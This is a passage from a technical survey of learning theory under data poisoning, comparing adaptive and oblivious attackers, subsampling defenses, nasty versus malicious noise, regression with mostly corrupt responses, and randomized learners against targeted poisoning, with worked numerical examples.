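In this example, the set contains either 1,000,000 labels or a random 100,000 of them. The learner can tell which by counting repeats, as in the birthday problem. A sample of 2,000 points contains about two million pairs, so it should have about two repeats if the set is large and about twenty if it is small. An oblivious attacker that deletes half of the distribution can at most double the frequency of any label, and so at most double the expected number of repeats. The learner can still easily distinguish an expected two to four repeats from an expected twenty to forty.

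An adaptive attacker deletes the repeats. If the learner draws 100,000 points from the small set, about 63,000 different labels turn up. The attacker keeps one copy each of 50,000 of them and deletes everything else. It does the same if the set is large. Either way, the learner receives 50,000 different labels. Since it doesn't know which labels belong to the small set, it can only guess which set they came from, even with 25 times as much data as it would need against an oblivious attacker.

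If the sets were a hundred times larger, the learner would need ten times as much data against the oblivious attacker and a hundred times as much against the adaptive one. The adaptive sample size therefore grows roughly as the square of the oblivious one. Private draws can't improve on this, because the attacker deletes the same points regardless of how the learner plans to use the rest.

A subsampling filter must therefore start from a pool of at least about n² points for some algorithms, even when the attacker can only delete points (K = 2). For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the lower bound is about a million points and the upper bound is 5 × 10¹⁵. The gap is even wider for mean testing. In the earlier example, n is 215,000 and the pool must have at least about a million points, while the general theorem, with 32 bits per coordinate and ε = 0.1, gives an upper bound of about 10⁴⁰. A learner would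 do better to skip subsampling and run the test designed for adaptive attackers on a million points.

### Why the pool must grow with K

The upper bound also contains the factor (ln K)², where K is the number of values the attacker can give a point. Blanc and Valiant show that for subsampling, some dependence on ln K is unavoidable. Their proof uses an algorithm designed to be hard to protect, taken from the 2022 paper by Blanc and colleagues. Each point is a string of D random bits, and the attacker can change a fixed share of the points to any string, so K = 2^D. The algorithm accepts only if every string in its sample matches at least one other in unusually many bits.

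An oblivious attacker almost never gets this algorithm to accept, because some clean strings remain in the sample and a random string is very unlikely to resemble anything the attacker chose beforehand.

An adaptive attacker can divide the clean strings in the pool into groups and build a new string for each group by bitwise majority vote. If a group has at most about D/ln n members, its majority string agrees with each of them more often than expected by chance. The attacker then fills its share of the pool with copies of these majority strings. If there are fewer than about n/ln n groups, a random subsample of n points will probably include at least two copies of every majority string. Each clean string in the subsample then has its group's majority string as a partner, and each copy has another copy, so the algorithm accepts.

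This attack works on any pool smaller than about nD/(ln n)², so the pool has to grow at least in proportion to D, and hence to ln K. For n = 1,000 and strings of 3,200 bits, the pool must have at least about 67,000 points. Nobody would want to run this algorithm. The result also applies only to the subsampling filter, so some other defense might avoid the dependence on K.

### A task that no amount of data makes possible

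On an infinite domain the gap can be unbounded, as Lechner and colleagues showed with the class of distributions mentioned earlier.

The learner has to approximate an unknown distribution that produces three kinds of points. Most are blanks. About one in a thousand, say, is a number picked at random from some finite set, and about one in a million is a tag that names the set. Without an attacker, the learner can wait for a tag, which identifies the distribution. The numbers are little help, because the set may be so large that no number ever appears twice. The learner then can't tell whether they come from a given huge set or from a far smaller part of it.

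An attacker that can delete points removes the tags, which takes only a tiny budget because tags are so rare. An attacker that can only add points plants false tags, and its success depends on whether it has seen the sample. Suppose the true set is huge and the attacker wants the learner to believe in a smaller one. If the attacker chooses the smaller set before seeing the sample, the sample will almost certainly contain numbers outside that set, which shows that the tag is false. If the attacker has seen the sample, it can choose a smaller set that contains every number in the sample, so the learner has two tags that both fit the data. If the smaller set is the true one, the attacker plants the tag of a huge set that contains it, and the learner faces the same choice.

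A wrong choice gives the learner an error of about one in a thousand, while the attacker needs a budget of only a few tens in a million. If the numbers and the tags both become rarer, and the tags become rarer faster, the ratio of error to budget grows without limit. Lechner and colleagues also construct a single adaptive attacker that defeats every learner, so private draws cannot be a remedy.

This doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem, whose pool size grows with ln K and so has no limit on an infinite domain. The attack needs sets of more than about m² numbers, so that a sample of m contains no repeats. On any finite domain, a learner that keeps collecting data will eventually get repeats and can use them to measure the set. Computers store data with finite precision, so no real dataset has an infinite domain, and the paper calls the task "somewhat contrived". But the result shows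 that a defense that works for every task must use more data as the domain grows, whether or not it relies on subsampling.

### When the learner knows both candidates

Seeing the data helps the attacker very little if the learner only has to decide which of two fully known distributions produced its sample. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* shows that, against an adaptive attacker with budget η, the learner needs at most a constant factor more data than against an oblivious attacker with budget 1.01η, and at least a constant fraction of the data it needs against an oblivious attacker with budget 0.99η. The same holds for any other small margin in place of 1%, with constants that depend on the margin.

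The best test in this setting gives each point a score for how strongly it favors one candidate over the other, caps the scores at both ends, and adds them up. An adaptive attacker can at most change ηn points from the highest score to the lowest. The worst oblivious attacker does the same to a random share of the points. With a slightly larger budget, the oblivious attacker will almost always change more than ηn points, so a test that withstands it also withstands the adaptive attacker.

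In Gaussian mean testing, the learner doesn't know μ, so it can't score points one at a time. It has to rely on how the points align with each other, which an attacker can arrange only if it sees them. A slightly larger budget doesn't make up for not seeing them. In the example with a million dimensions, an oblivious attacker would need a budget of about 4.6% to make the learner need as much extra data as an adaptive attacker could with 1%. If the learner did know μ, it would need only about 1/α² = 100 points, and the two attackers would be nearly equally effective.

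However, a small change in η can greatly change how much data the learner needs, even when both candidates are known. The paper gives an example with three possible values, one of which appears with probability 2η under the first candidate and never under the second. An oblivious attacker with budget η can make this value equally common under both, by removing half of its appearances in one case and adding false ones in the other. The learner must then rely on much smaller differences in how often the other two values appear. With η at one in a million, it needs about 16 billion points. If the attacker's budget is 10% smaller, the rare value remains slightly more common under the first candidate, and about 100 million points are enough. A learner that knows the budget only to within 10% must plan for the larger number of points, which in this example is about 160 times the smaller.

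## What subsampling leaves the attacker

A secret random subsample keeps the attacker from tailoring its corruptions to the points the learner trains on. The corrupt share stays at about η, though, and subsampling doesn't restrict what the attacker may do to a point.

Suppose a learner has a pool of a million emails for training a spam filter, and 1% of them, or 10,000, come from banks. Under nasty noise, an attacker with η = 1% can replace any 10,000 emails it chooses, so it replaces all the bank emails with other emails. The learner then secretly draws 10,000 emails from the pool. About 100 of them would have come from banks, but now none do, whichever emails the learner draws. The attacker didn't need to read the pool first, since it could have committed in advance to the rule "replace every bank email".

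Under malicious noise at the same rate, the attacker can replace only emails picked at random. These include only about 100 of the 10,000 bank emails, so the subsample still contains about 99 of the expected 100 bank emails.

### Replacing examples and adding them

Blanc and colleagues (2025) point out that the nasty attacker has two advantages over the malicious one. It sees the whole sample, and it can remove good examples as well as add bad ones.

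A subsampling filter removes the first advantage. By the equivalence theorem, a learner with a large enough pool does about as well as if the attacker had picked a distribution within total variation distance η of the true one and the learner had sampled from that. The attacker can still choose what to delete, because moving a distribution by η means removing any η of its probability and putting it elsewhere. Blanc and Valiant also show that malicious noise is equivalent to Huber contamination, in which the attacker only adds points, if the learner can collect polynomially more data. The remaining difference between nasty and malicious noise is therefore that nasty noise lets the attacker replace examples rather than only add them.

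The two kinds of noise can differ greatly only in what fast algorithms can achieve under them. With unlimited computing time, the difference is small, because a learner can search every function in the class for the one that agrees with the most examples. If the class is learnable from clean data, this search brings the error down to order η under either kind of noise.

### Learners that work on every input distribution

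In the standard model of learning, an algorithm must succeed on every input distribution, so deletions do it little harm. After the attacker removes η of the probability, the remaining clean examples still have correct labels, and their inputs follow a different distribution on which the algorithm also works. Relative to that distribution, the attacker has only added examples, and an algorithm that withstands malicious noise can handle these additions.

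Suppose the algorithm's error on the remaining inputs is ε. Those inputs make up 1−η of the true distribution, and at worst the algorithm is wrong on everything the attacker removed. Its overall error is then at most

ε(1−η) + η.

If the spam filter has an error of 2% under malicious noise at a rate of 1%, its error under nasty noise at the same rate is at most 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.01, or 2.98%. The added 0.01 accounts for the bank emails, which the filter may misclassify because its training data contained none. The full theorem multiplies this bound by 1.01, which gives 3.01%.

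This is close to the best possible conversion. For almost any class of functions, the lowest error that a deterministic classifier can guarantee is η/(1−η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise. Setting ε = η/(1−η) in the formula gives exactly 2η. With η = 1%, the error goes from 1.01% to 2%. (Classifiers that make some predictions at random can do better than these limits.)

The learner again needs a forbiddingly large pool, which grows as n⁴ as in the general theorem. A learner that needs a very small probability of failure δ must also collect about ln(1/δ)/ε² such pools. With ε = 2% and δ at one in a million, that is about 35,000 pools, ignoring constant factors. With clean data, the learner could split its sample into parts, train a model on each part but one, and use the last part to pick the best model. Blanc and colleagues show that this can fail under nasty noise because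 the attacker corrupts all the parts together, so the models are not independent of one another or of the data used to test them. They had to find another way to combine the models.

### Learners that know the input distribution

Many algorithms work only if their inputs follow a particular distribution, such as the uniform distribution. Deletions can break these algorithms because the remaining inputs no longer follow that distribution.

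Blanc and colleagues use this to build their arbitrarily large gap between the two noise rates. They assume, as most of cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Each function in their class has its own secret codeword, and the labels of some inputs reveal bits of it. The remaining labels come from a pseudorandom function whose key depends on the codeword, so a fast algorithm that doesn't know the codeword can only guess them.

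Every codeword contains few ones. A nasty attacker changes each example that reveals a 1 so that it reveals a 0. The learner then sees only zeros, whatever the codeword was. If one example in ten reveals a bit, and 1% of the bits are ones, the attacker has to change only 0.1% of the data.

A malicious attacker can only contradict the ones, so the learner treats those bits as missing. The code lets a fast algorithm narrow the possibilities to a short list even when a large share of the bits is missing, and the learner then tests each candidate on the labels from the pseudorandom function. The attacker would have to contradict most of the codeword, including zeros, to defeat the learner. Blanc and colleagues can make the ratio between the two noise rates as large as they like by choosing codewords with fewer ones.

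Subsampling does not help against the rule "turn every revealed 1 into a 0". The attacker can follow it without knowing the codeword, the sample or the draw. The altered pool contains only zeros, so a random subsample of it does too. Any other way of selecting examples at random would have the same result.

### Algorithms that ignore contradictions

The gap is at most a factor of two if the learner withstands malicious noise with an algorithm that ignores contradictory examples, meaning that its output doesn't change when the same input is added twice, once with each label. Algorithms that rely only on correlations between the labels and functions of the inputs have this property because the opposite labels cancel out.

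Against an algorithm of this kind, a malicious attacker can imitate deleting a good example by adding a copy with the opposite label, because the pair has no effect. To imitate a replacement, the attacker needs two additions, one to cancel the good example and one to insert the bad one. An algorithm that tolerates malicious noise at a rate of 2% can therefore be converted into one that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below 1%, on the same input distribution and with almost the same error. The proof also uses Blanc and Valiant's theorem to show that extra data and a private draw make up for the nasty attacker's knowledge of the sample. The tolerable noise rate is still halved because the nasty attacker can delete examples as well as add them.

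If one-way functions exist, no general conversion can do better than half. Suppose 1.5% of the examples reveal a secret key and the rest are useless without it. A nasty attacker with a budget of 0.8% can flip the labels of half the revealing examples. These then contradict the other half, and the key can't be recovered. A malicious attacker with a budget of 1% can only add false examples. The true ones still outnumber them by about three to two, and an error-correcting code repairs any bits of the key where false examples outnumber true ones.

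The classes that produce gaps larger than two are artificial. Blanc and colleagues leave open whether any natural class of functions requires an algorithm that uses contradictions. If none does, the power to delete chosen examples gives the attacker an advantage of about a factor of two in η.

### Regression when most responses are corrupt

In regression, a learner can tolerate corruption in far more than half of the responses if the noise is covariate-independent.

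d'Orsi and colleagues give a simple algorithm that shows why. With a single input x, each response y is the slope times x plus an error, so y/x equals the slope plus error/x. If x is normally distributed around zero and independent of the error, error/x is positive as often as it is negative. The median of all the ratios is therefore close to the slope, however large the errors are. With d inputs, the algorithm does this for each one in turn, treating the others as part of the error. It then subtracts its estimate from the responses and repeats the procedure on fresh data. The running time is proportional to the size of the dataset.

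The main estimator's error rate, given earlier, is d/((1−η)²n), so a learner with 90% of its responses corrupt needs about 100 times as much data as a learner with none to reach the same error. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. A response counts as clean if its error is at most 1, so the attacker could add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of about 1/(1−η) and still leave a share of about 1−η of the responses clean. Even a method designed for normal noise would then have a squared error of order d/((1−η)²n).

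The information about each coefficient must also be spread over many points. If 99% of the responses are corrupt and some input is nonzero in only 20 points, there is an 82% chance that the responses at all 20 are corrupt, in which case that input's coefficient cannot be recovered.

A 2025 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues gives evidence that, when the clean responses are exact, fast algorithms need far more than the d/(1−η) points that are enough with unlimited computing time. In their hard case, the errors follow a bell curve but take only evenly spaced values, about 1−η apart. These values include zero, so a share of about 1−η of the responses is exactly right. But an algorithm that works from estimated averages can hardly distinguish these errors from ordinary normal noise. They prove that any efficient algorithm of this type needs at least about √d/(1−η)² points. With d = 100 and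 99% corruption, roughly 10,000 points are enough with unlimited time, while these efficient algorithms need at least roughly 100,000 and the best known ones need roughly 1,000,000.

Other work extends the approach to related tasks. *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers* (2021) covers principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in a dataset, and regression in which only a few inputs matter. *Robust Sparse Regression with Non-Isotropic Designs* (Liu and Novikov, 2024) allows two attackers at once. One adds errors to most of the responses without regard to the inputs, and the other sees the data and may corrupt a small fraction of the points in any way.

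### Sixty percent of the responses set to −x

As the earlier example with the line y = 2x showed, these guarantees fail if the errors may depend on the inputs, and subsampling doesn't restore them. Suppose the true relation is y = x, with no noise, and x is normally distributed around zero. The learner collects a million points. The attacker picks 600,000 of them at random and sets their responses to −x. The learner then secretly draws 1,000 of the million points.

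About 600 of the 1,000 points lie on the false line y = −x. The number varies by only about 15 from draw to draw, so the chance that half or fewer of the points lie on that line is less than one in a billion. The median of the ratios y/x is −1, and a least-squares fit gives a slope of −0.2. A larger subsample would only bring the corrupt share closer to 60%.

No other method can solve the problem. The pool would have the same distribution if the true slope were −1 and the attacker had set 40% of the responses to x. A learner that withstands 60% corruption must also withstand 40%, so it would have to answer 1 in one case and −1 in the other without being able to tell them apart. It is wrong at least half the time in at least one case, whatever private draws it makes.

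This attack does damage only because the attacker matches the errors to the inputs. The attacker adds −2x to 60% of the responses, so relative to the true line, 40% of the errors are zero and the rest are spread symmetrically around zero. If the attacker had assigned the same errors to the points at random, the median ratio would be 1 and the learner would recover the true slope.

A random subsample can't undo the match, because it keeps each response with its input. Neither can the more elaborate procedure from d'Orsi and colleagues' analysis. It draws points at random with replacement and, with probability one half, flips the signs of a point's input and response together. This makes covariate-independent errors symmetric, but a flip moves the false point (3, −3) to (−3, 3), which is still on the false line.

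### Why the equivalence theorem allows this

The oblivious attacker in the theorem commits to its rule in advance, but the rule can depend on the point it changes. Even an attacker that can change only labels can relabel the inputs with any function that differs from the true one on at most a fraction η of them, including one that gives −x on 60% of the inputs.

The theorem therefore guarantees only that a learner with a filter does about as well against an adaptive attacker as the same learner without the filter does against this rule. Every learner fails against this rule, so the guarantee is useless here. Subsampling can make an adaptive attacker no more dangerous than an oblivious one, but the noise can still depend on the covariates.

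### Smaller budgets

If η is well below one half, a learner can limit the damage even when the errors depend on the inputs. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions of this problem. The table gives the best possible error for three of them when the inputs are normally distributed and the clean responses have normal noise with standard deviation σ.

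| What the attacker may do | Order of the best possible error | With unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Add errors unrelated to the inputs | σ√d/((1−η)√n) | Falls to zero, even if η is near 1 |
| Fit false responses to the inputs, at points that chance selects | σ(√(d/n) + η/√ln(nη²/d + e)) | Falls to zero very slowly, if η is small enough |
| Fit false responses to the inputs and choose which inputs to attack | σ(√(d/n) + η) | Stays at order ση |

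In the second case, a learner with a single input can keep only the points with large inputs, where an error in the response affects the slope less. A response that is off by 0.3 shifts the implied slope by 0.3 when x = 1, but only by 0.1 when x = 3. Because the corrupt points are chosen at random, the corrupt share among these points is no higher than elsewhere.

The gain is modest. Ignoring constants, with η = 10% and a million points, the error falls from about 0.1σ to 0.033σ, and a trillion points would reduce it only to about 0.021σ. With many inputs, the same paper gives strong evidence that no fast algorithm can reduce the error below order ση.

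An attacker can stop the learner from using this method by choosing which inputs to attack. About 10% of normally distributed inputs are more than 1.64 standard deviations from zero, so an attacker with a 10% budget can corrupt every response in that range. As with nasty and malicious noise, it matters whether the attacker or chance selects the points. Under a subsampling filter, the attacker can still choose, because its rule may treat large inputs differently from small ones. The learner's error then stays at order ση however much data it collects.

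### What would have to be secret

A learner would have to hide the inputs to make the errors independent of them. None of these papers proposes this defense, but it follows from d'Orsi and colleagues' model, in which the errors are fixed before the inputs are drawn at random.

Suppose an attacker programs a learner's instrument to add errors of the attacker's choice to 600 of 1,000 readings. The learner then secretly draws the 1,000 inputs from a normal distribution. The errors can't depend on the inputs, so the learner can recover the slope even though 60% of the readings are wrong. If these private draws leak before the attacker programs the instrument, the attacker can make it add −2x to 600 of the readings, where x is the input, and the learner will find a slope of −1 instead of 1. A learner that collects web pages can't use this defense, because whoever writes a page determines both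 the input and the response.

Hiding the inputs is not enough if the attacker can overwrite readings instead of adding to them. Such an attacker could set 600 readings to zero without knowing any of the inputs. The error in each is then −x, which depends on the input, and the median ratio is 0. In this example, the learner could still work out that the slope is 1, because an attacker that didn't know the inputs could not have produced 400 readings that match them exactly. But the guarantee for added errors doesn't cover overwriting. Diakonikolas and colleagues treat it as a separate model in their 2026 paper, and know of no earlier work on it.

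The inputs must also vary. d'Orsi and colleagues give an example in which every input equals 1 and the responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The slope could be 0, with errors between 0 and 1, or 1, with errors between −1 and 0, and more data would not determine which is correct.

*Distribution-Independent Regression for Generalized Linear Models with Oblivious Corruptions* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2023) shows that this kind of ambiguity is the only obstacle for a much wider class of models, in which the response is an increasing function of a weighted sum of the inputs, plus errors that don't depend on the inputs. The learner can't identify the right function if some quite different candidate equals the true function plus a constant on nearly all inputs, because the attacker can supply the constant. In that case, the paper's algorithm returns a list of candidates, at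 least one of which is close to the truth. Otherwise, it returns a single answer, even when most of the responses are corrupt.

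## Predicting one targeted example with secret or public coins

A poisoner may care about only one prediction, such as whether a bank's model approves a particular loan application. Theorists describe targeted poisoning as a game. The attacker picks a distribution of labeled examples, and n training examples and one target example are drawn at random from it. The attacker sees all of them, including the target's label, and may replace up to ηn of the training examples. The learner trains on the resulting data without knowing the target, and loses if it mislabels the target.

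The attacker can prepare a different corruption for every target, so a learner can do well on average and still lose this game. If a learner copies the label of the most similar training example, the attacker can make it misclassify the target by planting a mislabeled copy of the target in the training data. That one copy would hardly change the learner's average error, but the attacker can do the same to any target.

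### Budgets that shrink as the data grow

In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) distinguished attackers that know the learner's random draws from attackers that don't. They assumed that some hypothesis in the learner's class labels everything correctly, and that the number of corrupted examples, b, grows more slowly than n, so η shrinks to zero.

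If the attacker doesn't know the random draws, the learner can train on a single random subsample of √(n/b) examples. If 100 of a million examples are corrupt, the subsample has 100 examples and at most a 1% chance of including a corrupt one. If the draw leaks, the attacker can use its 100 changes to replace the whole subsample.

If the attacker does know the draws, the learner can instead divide the data into √(nb) groups, train a model on each, and let the models vote. In the same example, this means 10,000 groups of 100, and the attacker's changes reach at most 100 of the 10,000 models. (If the attacker can also reorder the data, the learner uses a hash function to assign examples to groups.)

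Gao and colleagues also showed that learning can fail if η stays constant. In their example, the inputs lie on two circles, one directly above the other, and the correct label depends on which circle an input is on. The attacker flips the labels on a short arc around the target and on the diametrically opposite arc of the other circle. The horizontal plane between the circles no longer separates the two labels, but a plane tilted by at least 45 degrees separates them perfectly. Any learner that locates the separating plane more and more precisely as its data grow will settle on the tilted plane and mislabel the target. The attacker can do this to any target, so the error approaches 100%, however small η is.

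### When some hypothesis is perfect

A learner can avoid this attack by giving up some precision. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) also uses voting models, but fixes the size of each group at about 1/(7η) examples, however much data the learner has. With η = 1%, a group has about 14 examples, so 10,000 examples make about 700 groups. An attacker that changes 100 examples reaches at most 100 groups, so it can change the vote only on targets that more than a third of the models would have mislabeled anyway.

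The resulting error depends on the VC dimension v of the hypothesis class, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The class of cutoffs on a single number, with the label 1 above the cutoff, has v = 1, and the class of linear classifiers with nine features has v = 10. Hanneke and colleagues prove that their learner's error is at most 42vη, and that no learner can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

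For example, suppose v = 10, η = 1%, and nine of the inputs are rare, with a probability of 0.5% each. In 10,000 examples, each rare input appears about 50 times. If the target is one of them, the attacker can relabel every copy, which leaves the learner with no information about the true label. The target is a rare input 4.5% of the time. If the true labels are random, the learner gets those targets wrong at least half the time, so its error is at least 2.25%.

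Private draws can't reduce this error, because the attacker has removed the information. The learner that attains the order vη makes no random draws, since it forms its groups from consecutive examples. So when some hypothesis is perfect, the learner needs neither randomness nor secrecy.

### Why deterministic learners fail at a coin toss

The situation changes in the agnostic case, where no hypothesis is perfect. The simplest example is a biased coin. The learner sees n tosses and must predict one more. The attacker sees all n + 1 tosses and may alter a fraction η of the first n.

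Suppose the coin is fair, n = 10,000 and η = 1%, and the learner predicts whichever side came up more often. The number of heads typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, and the attacker may change 100 tosses. The attacker can therefore nearly always make the wrong side the majority, so the learner is wrong about 98% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. More data makes the learner worse, because with a million tosses the number of heads typically differs from half by about 500, while the attacker may change 10,000 tosses.

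Hanneke and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner has this weakness. A sensible learner predicts tails when every toss is tails and heads when every toss is heads. As the coin's probability of heads goes from 0 to 1, the probability that the learner predicts heads also rises continuously from 0 to 1, so for some coin it is one half. A theorem about random sequences then implies that almost every sample from that coin is within roughly √n changes of a sample that leads to the opposite prediction. The attacker can make those changes whenever the learner would have been right.

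Their deterministic learner can still keep its error below a constant times the best hypothesis's error, plus a term of order vη. This bound is useful if the best hypothesis is nearly perfect, but it guarantees nothing if that hypothesis has an error of 50%. They left open whether random draws could help.

### A majority of 101 tosses

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) answered that question in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*. They measure excess error, which is the learner's error under attack minus the error of the best hypothesis in the class without an attack. A randomized learner can keep its excess error to order √(vη), up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can do better.

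For a coin, the learner can secretly draw about 1/η tosses and follow their majority. If η = 1%, it might draw 101. The attacker can shift a fair coin's share of heads from 50% to 49% or 51%. This changes the expected number of heads among the 101 by only one, while the number varies by about five from draw to draw. The learner is wrong about 58% of the time instead of 98%. For the worst possible coin, its excess error is about nine percentage points.

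### How much any learner must lose

The lower bound of Chornomaz and colleagues comes from a conflict between accuracy and resistance to poisoning. A learner that ignores the data and guesses at random is immune to poisoning, but it does badly on a coin that nearly always lands heads. Following the data closely lets it do well on such a coin, but also lets the attacker steer it.

Let G(p) be the probability that the learner predicts heads after seeing clean tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. If the target toss is heads, the attacker makes the sample look as if it came from a coin with bias p − η. If the target is tails, it imitates a coin with bias p + η. For a fair coin and η = 1%, the learner's error is then

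½(1 − G(0.49)) + ½G(0.51) = ½ + ½(G(0.51) − G(0.49)).

The excess error is half the increase in G from 0.49 to 0.51. For any other coin, it is at least half the increase in G from p − η to p + η.

Suppose the learner's excess error never exceeds E. On a clean coin with p = 0.6, predicting tails adds 0.2 to the expected error, so the learner may predict tails with probability at most 5E. The same holds for heads at p = 0.4. G must therefore rise by at least 1 − 10E between p = 0.4 and p = 0.6. If this range is split into ten intervals of width 0.02, G rises by at least (1 − 10E)/10 in at least one of them. The attacker chooses the coin in the middle of that interval, which makes the excess error at least (1 − 10E)/20. This can't be more than E, so E is at least 1/30, or 3.3 percentage points.

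This calculation treats the attacker as changing the coin's bias rather than individual tosses, which makes little difference when n is large. For general η, the range is about 2√η wide and contains about 1/√η intervals, which gives a bound of order √η.

A class with VC dimension v can label v inputs in every possible way, so it is at least as hard to learn as v separate coins. The sample contains about n/v tosses of each coin. The attacker spends its whole budget on the target coin, so it can corrupt a fraction vη of that coin's tosses, and the √η for a single coin becomes √(vη). If the attacker chose all the biases according to a pattern, the learner could infer the target coin's bias from the other coins. Chornomaz and colleagues prevent this by drawing each bias independently from a distribution that is hard for every learner.

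Collecting more data doesn't remove the excess error. For every learner, there is a single distribution on which the attacker can force an excess of order √(vη) at infinitely many sample sizes.

### Choosing hypotheses with exponential weights

A majority vote over a small subsample works for coins because the attacker has to change several of the drawn tosses to overturn it. Other learning algorithms may change their output after a single change to a small sample. Chornomaz and colleagues therefore use the full sample and make the choice of hypothesis random. If L(h) is the share of training examples that hypothesis h mislabels, the learner picks h with probability proportional to

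e^(−tL(h)).

The parameter t determines how strongly the learner favors accurate hypotheses. With t = 8.3, a hypothesis that mislabels 10% more of the sample than another is 0.43 times as likely to be picked.

An attacker that changes a fraction η of the sample can change each L(h) by at most η. The odds that the learner predicts 1 on any given input then change by at most a factor of e^(2tη), which changes the probability by at most about tη/2. A small t therefore protects against the attacker, but it also makes the learner pick worse hypotheses. In a class of m hypotheses, this adds at most (ln m)/t to the average error on the sample. Setting t = √((ln m)/η) keeps both the change in probability and the added error to order √(η ln m).

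A single coin has two hypotheses, "heads" and "tails". With η = 1%, t is 8.3, and the two bounds add up to about 12.5 percentage points for a large sample. The actual excess error for the worst coin is about 6.6 points. The table compares v = 1 and v = 10, with the lower bounds for coins from the argument above.

| With η = 1% | v = 1 | v = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| vη, the order of the error if some hypothesis is perfect | 1% | 10% |
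| √(vη), the order of the excess error otherwise | 10% | 32% |
| Guessing v coins: least excess error any learner can guarantee | at least 3.3 points | at least 11 points |
| Guessing v coins: excess error with exponential weights | 6.6 points | 21 points |

Many classes with a finite v contain infinitely many hypotheses, so ln m is infinite. For these classes, the learner first draws a small subsample, of 15 examples if v = 10 and η = 1%. It keeps one hypothesis for each way the class can label those 15 inputs, which leaves at most about 31,000, and applies exponential weights to these using other data. The chance that the subsample contains a corrupt example is also of order √(vη).

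The constants for general classes are poor. Chornomaz and colleagues prove an upper bound on the excess error of 36√(vη) ln(e/(vη)), which is below 100% only if vη is less than about four in a million. For realistic budgets, their theorem shows how the excess error scales but does not guarantee any particular value.

### Publishing the random number

Chornomaz and colleagues prove that for every private learner there is a public one that does at least as well, even against an attacker that sees all its random draws. This holds even though both randomized learners for the coin seem to depend on secrecy. An attacker that knows which 101 tosses the learner will use can control their majority. If the attacker knows every random number in advance, the learner is a deterministic function of the data, and deterministic learners fail.

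The public learner draws one number u uniformly between 0 and 1, uses it for every dataset and every input, and may publish it before the attacker acts. Given a dataset S and an input x, it computes a(S, x), the probability that the private learner would predict 1. It predicts 1 if a(S, x) is greater than u, and 0 otherwise.

With η = 1% and a sample with 55% heads, the private exponential-weights learner predicts heads with probability 70%. By changing 1% of the tosses, the attacker can move this probability to anywhere from 66% to 73%. If the target toss is heads, the attacker lowers the probability to 66%, and the learner is wrong 34% of the time.

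Now suppose the learner has published u. If u is below 0.66, it will predict heads whatever the attacker does. If u is 0.70 or more, it would have predicted tails even without an attack. The attack changes the prediction only if u is between 0.66 and 0.70. The learner is wrong whenever u is 0.66 or more, which happens 34% of the time, as before.

The general proof uses the same reasoning. If the true label is 1, let a_min be the lowest value of a(S, x) that the attacker can reach. Against the private learner, the attacker chooses the dataset that attains a_min and wins with probability 1 − a_min. Against the public learner, it can win if and only if u is at least a_min, which also happens with probability 1 − a_min. If the true label is 0, the same argument applies to the highest value the attacker can reach. An attacker who sees u knows whether it will win, but has no better dataset to use.

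This is consistent with the failure of deterministic learners. Once u is fixed, there is a coin on which the learner nearly always loses. For u = 0.7, one that lands heads 55% of the time works, because the attacker can push the probability to either side of 0.7 as needed. But the distribution was fixed before the learner drew u, and for that coin, only about 7% of the possible values of u let the attacker do this.

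The order matters in practice because an attacker that could choose the coin after seeing u would choose this one and win every time. It would also win every time if it could search many inputs and target one for which a(S, x) is close to u. The theorem covers only randomly selected targets, so a learner whose attackers pick their own targets still has a reason to keep u secret.

### Computing the probability

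The private learner only has to pick one hypothesis at random, whereas the public learner must compute the probability of each prediction. With exponential weights and a moderate number of hypotheses, it can do this easily by adding up the weights of the hypotheses that predict 1 and dividing by the total weight. For the larger classes, it would also have to average over every possible small subsample, and there are usually far too many for this to be practical.

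It could instead run the private learner many times with fresh draws, keep all the resulting models, and predict 1 if the fraction of them predicting 1 exceeds u. With 10,000 runs, this fraction is typically within half a percentage point of the true probability, so the two rarely fall on different sides of u.

But this holds only if the attacker doesn't know the draws for those runs. An attacker that knows them can search an enormous number of datasets for one on which these 10,000 runs are unrepresentative. For a million 32-bit data points and η = 1%, a standard counting argument needs about 1.4 billion runs to guarantee that the estimate is within one percentage point on every dataset the attacker could produce. The learner could keep the draws secret, but then it might as well run the private learner once. Chornomaz and colleagues state that the public learner can be constructed efficiently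 from the private one, but their proof uses the exact probability.

### Why a leaked subsample is different

When the learner uses a random subsample, an attacker needs to change different points for each draw. No single corrupted dataset is bad for most draws, but an attacker that knows the draw can choose the worst dataset for it.

For a given target x, a dataset S affects the prediction only through the number a(S, x). Whatever the draw of the threshold u, the attacker wants to push this number in the same direction, either as low or as high as possible, so one dataset is the worst for every draw. Secrecy helps only when the best attack depends on the draw, so keeping u secret doesn't help here.

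For example, suppose a rule accepts a set of coin tosses if the number of heads is divisible by 100. An attacker with η = 1% can force acceptance every time if the subsample is published, but cannot raise the chance of acceptance above 1.02% if it is secret. The learner could instead calculate the probability that a random subsample would pass, which depends only on the number of heads in the pool, and accept if this probability is greater than a published u. The attacker can then force acceptance only if u is below 0.0102, so its chance is again 1.02%.

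This conversion works because the learner gives a yes-or-no answer. With three labels, an attack can shift probability from the correct label to either of the others, so the datasets can no longer be ordered on a single scale. An algorithm that outputs a whole model or a list of numbers has the same problem. The theorem for targeted prediction therefore doesn't show that subsampling can go without secrecy in general.

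### Differential privacy as a defense

Exponential weights are also a standard tool of differential privacy, which limits how much a learner's output can reveal about any one person's data. A randomized learner is ε-differentially private if replacing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. Replacing k examples then changes it by at most a factor of e^(kε). For exponential weights, ε is 2t/n. With 10,000 tosses and t = 8.3, ε is about 0.0017, so an attacker who changes 100 tosses can increase the probability of any outcome by at most about 18%.

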